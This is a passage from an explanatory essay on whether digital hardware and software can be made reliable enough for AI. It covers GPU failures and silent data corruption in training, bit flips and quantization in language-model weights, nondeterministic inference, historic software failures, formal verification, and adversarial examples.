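3. At the end of that step, the returning group contributes a gradient of zeros. It receives the same total as every other group, makes the same changes and so has the same weights again.

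In a test with 98,000 GPUs, continuing to train without the group that contained a failed GPU reduced the delay from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80 per cent. While a group is missing, the network learns from fewer examples per step, but experiments with 256 GPUs suggest that this does not significantly harm the finished model. As critics say, one broken part can stop a digital machine. Engineers changed this with software, using the same chips, so that losing a GPU only slows training temporarily, which is a form of graceful degradation.

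### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without an error signal, which makes it harder to notice than a crash. The cause is often a slight manufacturing defect or ageing, and the errors may appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain data. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory and in transit, but they do not detect when a circuit multiplies incorrectly. When several GPUs train a network together, they add up their gradients, so a wrong gradient from one GPU changes the weights on all of them.

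Silent corruption is much rarer than crashing. Google expected it to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). In Meta's run with 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

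Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how such chips affect a network in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for giving wrong results, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines always produced exactly the same numbers in this set-up, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

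Three of the machines made no errors in the first test, while the worst got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. Some wrong numbers were off by more than a hundred times the correct value. But the gradients, which combine very many results, were nearly right. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size.

Small errors in the gradients still added up over many steps. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, however many errors they made, probably because training can take many slightly different paths and even a tiny disturbance is enough to switch it to another. Yet the training loss, the measure of error that developers watch, stayed almost identical, so by that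 measure the different models were about equally good.

Further training of an existing model, Mistral-7B, usually gave the same result. Ma and colleagues found that reordering the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to one set of questions about everyday situations. Most faulty machines had no larger effect. On three faulty machines, however, the training loss spiked. Two of the models recovered because there was enough training left. The third spike came near the end of training, and that model got every question wrong, while its counterpart on the healthy machine scored 91 per cent. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other tasks.

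These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of one faulty machine in a large run, because the faulty machine did all the calculations for its model. But they were short, and some problems may appear only in longer runs or larger models. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected artificial faults while training models from scratch, and did find sudden spikes in the loss as well as lasting drift. They largely prevented the damage by detecting suspicious changes to the weights and recalculating the latest step.

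Google used the same idea for Gemini 2.5. Whenever a training step looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated it and compared each chip's results. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of all steps, and 6 per cent of these repeats, or about one in every 6,700 training steps, revealed genuine corruption. Google can now find a faulty chip within minutes instead of hours.

This method can miss corruption when the training loss still looks normal, as it did in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments. Google's Ironwood chip, introduced in 2025, therefore also checks calculations at random. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that when some of the chip's circuits are idle, they repeat a neighbouring circuit's work and the chip compares the answers. This takes no extra time and has found defective chips that had passed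 every other test. Wan and colleagues report that a standard diagnostic tool from the chipmaker Nvidia finds only 70 per cent of such faults, so nobody can be sure how much corruption still goes unnoticed.

Both of Google's methods work only because healthy digital chips produce identical bits when they do the same calculation in the same order.

### One wrong bit in a finished network

Once training ends, no later weight updates will repair a bit flip in memory. The error can affect every answer until someone reloads the weights. As with the 32-bit format, the harm depends mainly on which bit flipped.

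Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which Google introduced for its AI chips. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The value follows from the same formula as in the 32-bit format, with a shorter fraction. The number 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit gives these results:

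| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent and fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| First fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Second exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

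Nearly all the weights of a trained language model lie between −2 and 2. Only a flip of the top exponent bit can take such a weight outside this range, so a random flip among its 16 bits has about a one in 16 chance of producing a huge number. That number dominates the sums it enters, and later multiplications may exceed the largest value the format can hold.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how random bit flips affected three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights each. The models worked on 13 sets of tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each trial, the researchers flipped one randomly chosen bit, either in a weight or in an intermediate result, while the model was producing an answer. The experiments used float16, another 16-bit format, which has five exponent bits.

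Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers. These losses are small given that every answer had a fault, a far higher rate than real hardware produces. Flipping two bits in the same weight lowered accuracy more than flipping one. Microsoft's Phi model averaged about 65.5 per cent over all the tasks without faults, 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two.

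The average hides a large difference between bits. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84 per cent without faults, at least 80 per cent when any bit other than the top exponent bit flipped, and 63 per cent when the top exponent bit flipped. Huang and colleagues also found bfloat16 more fragile than float16, because its longer exponent means a flip can change a value by more. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 in float16, but into about 10³⁸ in bfloat16. Whole numbers with few bits were the most tolerant format, since they have no exponent.

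The harm an error does also depends on where in the network it occurs. Phi has 32 blocks of layers, and errors in the first 29 did less harm than errors in the last three. Each block rescales its inputs and adds its own results to them, which tends to shrink earlier errors, but an error near the end passes through few other blocks before it reaches the answer. In long answers, a few words are also much more sensitive to errors than the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that these are words that everything afterwards depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation.

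### Protecting a network against wrong bits

Error-correcting codes, the first protection, repair single flipped bits in memory so well that *ReaLM* (2025) studies only errors in calculation. But some GPUs and some small memories inside chips lack full protection.

The largest errors are also the easiest to detect. A range check records the range of values each layer produces in normal use, then caps or replaces any value far outside it. If a layer normally produces values between −50 and 50, a value of 10³⁸ is obviously wrong. A range check cannot detect a change from 0.5 to 0.75, but the network can usually tolerate such an error.

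Checksums can detect smaller errors. Suppose a chip has to multiply two rows of inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the weights 5 and 6. The results are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56. The chip can also add the two rows first, giving (4, 6), and then multiply by the weights to get 4×5 + 6×6 = 56. If the totals differ, the chip has made an error. For large tables of numbers, this check takes a small fraction of the work of the multiplication.

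Huang and colleagues estimate that checksums on the most sensitive layers, which do just under a third of the multiplications, would prevent 80 to 90 per cent of the lost accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect the errors on their faulty machines. One difficulty is that rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a working chip, so a small fault can look like rounding. They concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to find real corruption.

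Repeating calculations to catch errors can take little extra time if developers choose the right ones to repeat. In Huang and colleagues' tests, generating only the first word of the answer twice revealed 82 per cent of the harmful faults and delayed that word by about 3 per cent. For training, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the calculations that determine how strongly each word in a text should influence the others, because errors there had the most lasting effects. With some additional checks, this kept the training of two small models close to normal and took 1.65 to 6.76 per cent more time.

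*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) proposes comparing the damaged network with a clean copy after a fault to locate the affected layers. Attackers can also cause bit flips deliberately, and tests with random flips underestimate this danger because an attacker can choose the most harmful bits.

### How much can a network lose?

Developers deliberately make small changes to nearly all of a network's numbers through quantization, whereas hardware faults change a few numbers, sometimes by a lot. The simplest method of quantization divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.8 and each is stored in 4 bits, developers can use 15 evenly spaced values, about 0.114 apart, and a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.34. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140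 gigabytes to about 35.

A network can tolerate this because the rounding errors partly cancel. If a unit adds up 4,096 products with independent errors of similar size, the total error is typically about 64 times a single error, not 4,096 times.

Rounding a neural network's weights does much less harm if the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate for each rounding error. In *GPTQ* (2022), Elias Frantar and colleagues compared this method with simple rounding on a language model with 175 billion weights. They measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it has to choose between at each point in a text, so lower is better. At 16 bits per weight, the perplexity was 8.34. Simple rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, but the compensating method raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, simple rounding ruined the model, raising its perplexity into the thousands,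 while the compensating method raised it only to 8.68.

Low precision is now common. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with more than 90 per cent of their weights stored in about 4 bits each. Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood can train networks with 8-bit numbers twice as fast as with 16-bit ones. Lower precision usually loses some accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used simple 8-bit arithmetic in one sensitive type of layer, Phi became more resistant to bit flips, but its accuracy without faults fell by about one percentage point. Chips also tend to keep more bits for the running total while they add up the products.

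A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, and the measurements of synapses showed about two to 26 distinguishable sizes. Neither artificial networks nor brains seem to need finely graded connections, which weakens the argument that digital machines fail because they round numbers.

Networks can also work without many of their weights. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh set at least half the weights of very large language models to zero, without retraining, and lost little accuracy. They chose these weights carefully and adjusted the others, so the result doesn't show that a network would survive losing half its weights at random.

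Some models can also lose whole layers with little effect on their test scores. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive layers from several models and briefly retrained what remained. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed until the researchers had removed between a fifth and a half of the layers, depending on the model, and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Removing fewer layers may still cause damage that these tests miss, because errors have more chances to matter in a long chain of reasoning.

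A few weights, however, are indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one of the nearly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its accuracy on standard questions fell from about 70 per cent to about 35, roughly the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The critical weight creates one extremely large intermediate value, which later layers pass on. This value keeps the model from choosing words like "the" far too often.

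A language model does not spread its abilities evenly over its weights, and a few weights are critical. The brain has similar weak points, such as the brainstem. A random fault will almost never hit one critical weight among 7 billion. It is more likely to cause trouble by flipping a weight's top exponent bit, because in nearly every weight that flip can produce a huge number. Developers who know the few critical weights can keep spare copies of them in a few bytes of memory.

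### Why the same question can get different answers

Even without faults, a digital chip can get different results for the same sum, because the rounding depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the final sum rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1 after rounding. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer, about 1.0043.

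Language models can give varying answers even when developers tell them always to choose the most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in how the software divides long sums among a GPU's many processing cores. The service processes several users' requests together, and when there are few, the software may divide each sum into more parts so that all the cores have work. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the service is. Repeating exactly the same group of requests normally gives exactly the same results, which would not happen if the variation came from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many programmers had thought.

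The differences are tiny, but they can determine which of two almost equally probable words comes next. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run, with a different hardware set-up, gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Since the model bases each word on those before it, the rest of the two answers can then be quite different.

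Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, so a difference in the output doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

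The score can also change in longer calculations. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of GPUs and in how many questions the GPUs processed together. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in bfloat16, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared in the 32-bit format. Nine points is fewer than three of the 30 problems, and on a set of 500 problems the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. But a researcher who runs a small test once could easily mistake the effect of rounding for a real difference between two models.

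More precise arithmetic makes such changes rarer, and Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Exact repeatability requires a fixed order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant programs so that they always divide a sum in the same way, however many requests there are. For example, they may always split 1,000 numbers into three parts of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the programs ran more slowly, and a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

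Repeatability can also matter for training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by rewarding it for good answers to mathematics problems. At first, the software that generated the answers rounded differently from the software that adjusted the weights, and the model's performance collapsed partway through training. When both produced exactly the same numbers, training went smoothly. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse, so exact agreement helped but was not essential.

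*DiFR* (2025) points out that this repeatability holds only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Companies that offer the same model often use different chips and software, so anyone comparing their answers has to allow for small differences in rounding.

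## Can complex software be made reliable enough?

Majority voting and error-correcting codes cannot correct a mistake in the program itself. Lanier and Ray based much of their case against digital machines on such design faults.

### Why software breaks

Lanier wrote in Edge in 2000 that software "breaks before it bends". An overloaded wooden shelf sags before it snaps, which warns its owner, but a program may work perfectly until some small condition changes and then stop altogether.

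This happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update referred to 21 inputs, but the program that used it supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it read from memory it was not allowed to use, and Windows crashed. A clerk given a form with one box too many would have left the extra box blank and continued. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) puts the number of crashed devices at 8.5 million. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion.

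Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe*, suspected that the founders of computer science had chosen the wrong starting point by thinking of information as pulses on a wire. One pulse means nothing by itself, so the sender and receiver must agree on a protocol in which the meaning of each bit depends on its place in the sequence. The parts of a large program exchange messages in the same way, and both sides have to follow the protocol exactly. Internet software can resend a damaged message, but only if the programs at each end work. If those programs may be faulty, so may the code that checks them. Shannon's problem of the watchman therefore applies to programmers' mistakes as well as to broken gates.

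Lanier thought programmers underestimate the problem because they learn on small programs, which usually work. Larger programs contain more old code, and pieces written at different times for different purposes often fit together badly. He predicted in Cato Unbound that brittle software would greatly slow any rapid technological takeoff.

Ray reached a similar conclusion by comparing software with chips. Engineers made chips more powerful by fitting more components onto them, without a matching increase in design complexity. Ray argued that software cannot be improved this way, so computing power could reach the human level without any program that used it intelligently.

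### Are living things less brittle?

The programmer Eric Raymond disputed Lanier's contrast with biology in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. He noted that a single mutation in a fruit fly's homeobox genes, which control where body parts form, can have drastic effects, such as legs growing where the antennae should be. He added that people rarely see the worst genetic failures because most of the victims die in the womb.

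Raymond is right that small genetic changes can be disastrous, as in Huntington's disease, but his point about the womb is weaker. About half of early miscarriages involve a missing or extra chromosome, which removes or adds tens of millions of genetic letters. But a newborn has roughly 60 to 70 small mutations that neither parent had, and most babies are healthy.

Programs are also less fragile than Lanier suggested. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. More than 30 per cent of the changes did not alter the results of the programs' own tests. Some of these changes may have done harm that the tests missed, and a random change to a program is still more dangerous than a random mutation in a person. But this is a difference of degree, and it has little to do with discreteness, since genes are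 also written in discrete symbols. A mutation can replace one of the four symbols with another, just as a bit flip replaces a 0 with a 1.

Raymond concluded that making software robust is a difficult but solvable engineering problem. His evidence was that Linux and Mac users had far less trouble than Windows users. He drew mostly on his own experience, but it suggests that some of the problems Lanier blamed on software in general came from particular products.

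### How large can a program get?

The largest programs of Ray's time had tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that people could manage ten times as many. Lanier set a lower limit. He predicted that without a new approach, nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines, in an interview quoted in Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*.

Google passed both limits. In *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported that the company kept about 2 billion lines of code in one shared collection in early 2015. About 25,000 developers worked on it, making 16,000 changes on a typical working day, and automatic tools made another 24,000.

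The comparison is not quite fair to Ray, because Google's collection contains many separate programs. The core of the Linux operating system, with about 40 million lines in 2025, is a better example of a single program. Most of its code operates particular devices, such as printers and graphics cards, and any one computer uses only a small part of it. Programmers can manage so much code because they divide it into pieces that hardly affect one another. A change to the code for one printer should not affect a graphics card, so whoever makes the change doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

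Ray was therefore wrong about size. His point about failure rates needs separate evidence, since a company can manage 2 billion lines of code even if they contain many mistakes.

### Aircraft and hospitals

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered Lanier with two examples of complex software that rarely fails: the programs that land aircraft and those that monitor patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software, and noted that human pilots had caused crashes.

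The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the program used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading made the program push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

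MCAS was not landing software, so these accidents don't strictly contradict Kurzweil. A Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam in 2009 comes closer to contradicting him. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level, so the automatic throttle cut the engines' power as it would just before touchdown. The crew noticed too late that they were losing speed, and nine people died.

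In both aircraft, the software did what its designers had specified. The MCAS code had no coding error such as a missing table entry. Boeing had decided that one sensor was enough and that pilots would quickly counteract any malfunction. The redesigned software compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

Medical software has also killed people. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. One software fault appeared only when an operator edited the treatment settings very quickly. An older model had the same fault, but separate safety circuits blocked the beam, so nobody was hurt. The manufacturer had removed those circuits from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

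These cases don't refute Kurzweil's general point. Fatal accidents on commercial jets are now much rarer than in the 1970s, when computers did far less of the flying. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to the decline. In *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil added that the Pentium's division fault had almost no repercussions. That was true for most users, but replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

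### What testing can show

Aviation authorities expect a fault that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli demonstrated in 1993 that testing alone cannot show that a program meets this standard.

Suppose that a program fails at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

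A program that just meets the aviation standard has λ = 10⁻⁹, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without failing. A program that fails ten times as often has a chance of only about 0.005 per cent, so a billion hours without a failure would be good evidence that a program fails less often than that. A much shorter test, such as one of 1,000 hours, could not distinguish the two programs, because both would almost certainly run without a failure.

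A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 11 years, but the test conditions would have to match real use, and any change to the program could make the earlier results irrelevant. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If the only evidence about a program is that it has worked for t hours, the chance that it will work for another t hours is about one half.

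The standard of one failure in a billion hours limits what people can safely entrust to a machine, not how intelligent the machine can be. No person works for a billion hours without a mistake, and people sleep for about a third of their lives. A program that crashed every day and restarted within a minute could still prove theorems or write good novels, as long as it saved its work. Testing can easily show that a program crashes less than once a day.

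### Several versions of the same program

Engineers have also tried running three different programs instead of three copies of one. Separate teams write them from the same description, and the machine acts on the majority result. If the teams' mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong far less often than any single program.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases.

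But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The programmers had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, several mishandled the same unusual arrangements of points.

Knight and Leveson later calculated that groups of three versions would, on average, have failed about 19 times less often than single ones. That is a large improvement, but it would have been several hundredfold if the versions had failed independently. Separate teams also work from the same specification. If three teams had written MCAS from a specification that called for a single sensor, all three versions could have pushed the nose down.

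### Proof and what it leaves out

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. Programmers first write a specification, which states precisely, in logic, what the program must do. They then prove that the code always meets the specification, and a proof-checking program verifies each step.

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues formally verified a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It exposed 144 faults that testing had missed.

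Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it has a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown faults in all. After six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations in the part of CompCert that the proof covers. The few faults they found in CompCert were in other parts.

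Every proof about software depends on assumptions. The original proof for seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine instructions were correct. Later research removed the need to trust the compiler, but no proof about a program can rule out a bit flip in the memory that holds it. The specification may also be wrong. A proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

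The other obstacle has been the labor that proofs require. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving all 40 million lines of Linux correct would take about 90,000 person-years. Engineers have therefore proved small, critical programs correct and used other methods to limit the effects of mistakes in the rest.

### Isolation and restart

One such method is isolation, which divides a system into compartments so that a failure in one cannot damage the others. A small kernel that has been proved correct can enforce the boundaries. In a project for DARPA, an American military research agency, engineers installed the seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter. They gave professional hackers full control of one compartment, but the hackers could not get from there to the flight controls, so protecting the flight controls did not depend on the software in that compartment being correct.

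Restarting works for many faults that depend on exact timing. In 1985, Jim Gray of Tandem Computers reported on 132 software failures in one of the company's programs. Each time, a backup running the same code took over from the last saved state, and in all but one case it continued without the same failure. Slightly different timing was enough to avoid the fault.

Both methods failed to prevent a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the company's network gateways, the servers through which users reach their email. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害* (2026), parts of the program could delay each other under heavy load as they waited for access to the same data, until the server stopped responding. The faulty change had been in use for about three months. Load tests had missed the defect because they used different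 traffic patterns and older machines with fewer processing cores, on which it was less severe.

Three ordinary events then coincided. About 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was offline, the system had moved Microsoft Teams traffic to the same gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. When the first servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to healthy ones. These ran the same code, so they became overloaded and stopped too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were unresponsive at the worst point.

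Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that a mechanism for containing such failures also failed, so the outage spread worldwide. Restarting did not help at first, because all the waiting requests arrived at once and overloaded the servers again. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateways into smaller zones and change how the system redirects traffic.

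This outage supports Lanier's description of large software. But overload also spreads through systems that do not compute, such as power lines. When one line fails, its current shifts to others, which may then fail too. The email service also tolerated the failure in one important respect. Other servers kept the incoming messages and tried again later, so Microsoft found no business email permanently lost.

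### Is AI making software more or less reliable?

Microsoft's outage was the first in a series. The next day, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems within the following week. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate that the series was the worst since August 2013.

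An Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, found that the government and the companies had no evidence that these outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The known causes differed. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that a newly installed router had flooded the aviation network with traffic. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

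AI did have an indirect role in at least one case. AI systems have become very good at finding security flaws, which organizations have to fix before attackers use them. The director of national intelligence said the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after such a fix. According to Observer, Microsoft's monthly security update fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, compared with 63 a year earlier.

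Each fix removes a fault but may introduce another. Suppose that one fix in 1,000 causes an outage somewhere. At 63 fixes a month, there would be an outage about once every 16 months, and at 1,235 there would be more than one a month. The software may be getting more secure against attackers but breaking down more often, at least until the backlog of old flaws shrinks.

AI systems also write a large share of new code, and they make design faults, as people do. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in which a careless solution would be insecure. The models wrote insecure code 45 per cent of the time. Better models and automatic checks can reduce such mistakes, but adding more code creates more places where they can occur.

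The same systems are making formal proof much easier. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. They succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which software finds many of the proof steps automatically. The rate was 44 per cent in Verus, a similar system for the programming language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. On an easier task, adding the hints that a checker needs to verify an existing Dafny program, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The models of late 2026 would probably do better on all these tasks. Most of the tasks were small, though, and a large system also needs proofs that its parts work together.

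A language model's unreliability doesn't matter when it writes such a proof, because the proof checker rejects every wrong proof and the model can try again. The remaining danger is a weak specification. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

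### From code to weights

Lanier's own remedy was to replace protocols with pattern recognition. The parts of a program would infer what was happening in one another, instead of exchanging exact codes. Clayton Lewis, in *Phenotropic Programming?* (2018), describes Lanier's example of two research teams that connect a simulated heart to a simulated lung. Today, the heart program would send an agreed message for each beat. In Lanier's scheme, the lung program would infer the beat from the movement of fluid and tissue, as a doctor might. Each inference could be slightly wrong, but a small change in one program would no longer make the other fail.

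Critics found the idea vague, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that Lanier had not yet said anything definite enough to answer. Lewis found only a few attempts to build on the idea in the following 15 years. In one, a system that manages a building's energy recognizes an oven by its pattern of power use, without receiving any message from it.

Trained neural networks come closer to what Lanier wanted, although he had a different architecture in mind. A conventional program that expects the date 2026-11-12 may reject "12 Nov", while a language model can interpret both. Networks also have the smoothness that Lanier found lacking in software, because training can improve them by making many small changes to their weights. Since networks and conventional programs run on the same digital chips, the brittleness Lanier described must come from how people write programs, not from the use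 of 0s and 1s.

Neural networks also avoid Ray's problem of unmanageable code. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, a program for running language models, has only about 700 lines but can run a model with 7 billion weights. Nobody has to maintain those weights one by one. Kurzweil correctly predicted in 2001 that such "self-organizing methods" would add complexity without the brittleness of explicit rules. Ray himself had suggested that programs might have to evolve because people could not design them. Commercial AI services still surround their networks with a great deal of ordinary code, which can fail like any other software.

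However, proof covers less of the system. Engineers could prove that all 700 lines multiply and add correctly, but this would not show that the model's answers are true. The model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and nobody can write a specification in logic for "gives good medical advice".

Researchers can prove some narrower properties. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that under certain conditions a network would never advise a turn in the wrong direction. Each network had only 300 units, and some proofs took many hours. In the worst case, the time known methods need grows exponentially with the number of units, and large language models have millions. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that a proved property can fail on a real chip if the proof ignores rounding.

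Another approach is to check the network's output instead of proving the network correct. Proof checkers do this for mathematics and for programs with a specification. In a robot or an aircraft, a small program that has been proved correct can let the network steer but take over if the machine approaches a limit, such as a minimum distance from other traffic. This works only where someone can define a wrong result precisely enough for a program to recognize it, and no such definition exists for a misleading biography or a bad business plan.

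## Do AI systems make strange mistakes because they run on digital hardware?

An AI system's answer can change completely after a trivial change in the input. This does little to show that digital hardware is the cause, even though a digital symbol also changes completely or not at all. A network that sorts pictures calculates a score for each category, and the scores change smoothly. The answer jumps when one category's score overtakes another's. It would jump on an analog machine too, because a machine that has to choose one label can't label a picture 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog.

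A fair test is to run the same trained network on digital and analog chips. If it makes fewer strange mistakes on the analog chip, and adding random noise on the digital chip does not reduce them as much, the critics have a good case that digital hardware is partly to blame. If adding noise works as well, the improvement does not depend on continuous signals.

### Altered pictures

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a network gets them wrong. For instance, a network may recognize a panda in a photograph but not in an altered copy that looks the same to people.

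*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The best network, which its developers had trained to resist such changes, got 79.7 per cent of the original photographs right and 62.3 per cent of the altered ones. Networks with ordinary training get almost none of the altered photographs right.

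Networks still work with rounding errors in nearly all their weights because those errors mostly cancel, but these tiny changes cause mistakes because their effects add up. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and every input changes by 0.01. Random changes typically shift the sum by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, every change increases the sum, and the total shift is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

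Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014. It does not depend on 0s and 1s, since a perfect analog adder would also be off by 100. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats a picture as a table of real numbers and concludes that small changes to the picture can fool most networks of a common type. The cause it identifies is mathematical and would apply on any hardware.

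### Mistakes without an attacker

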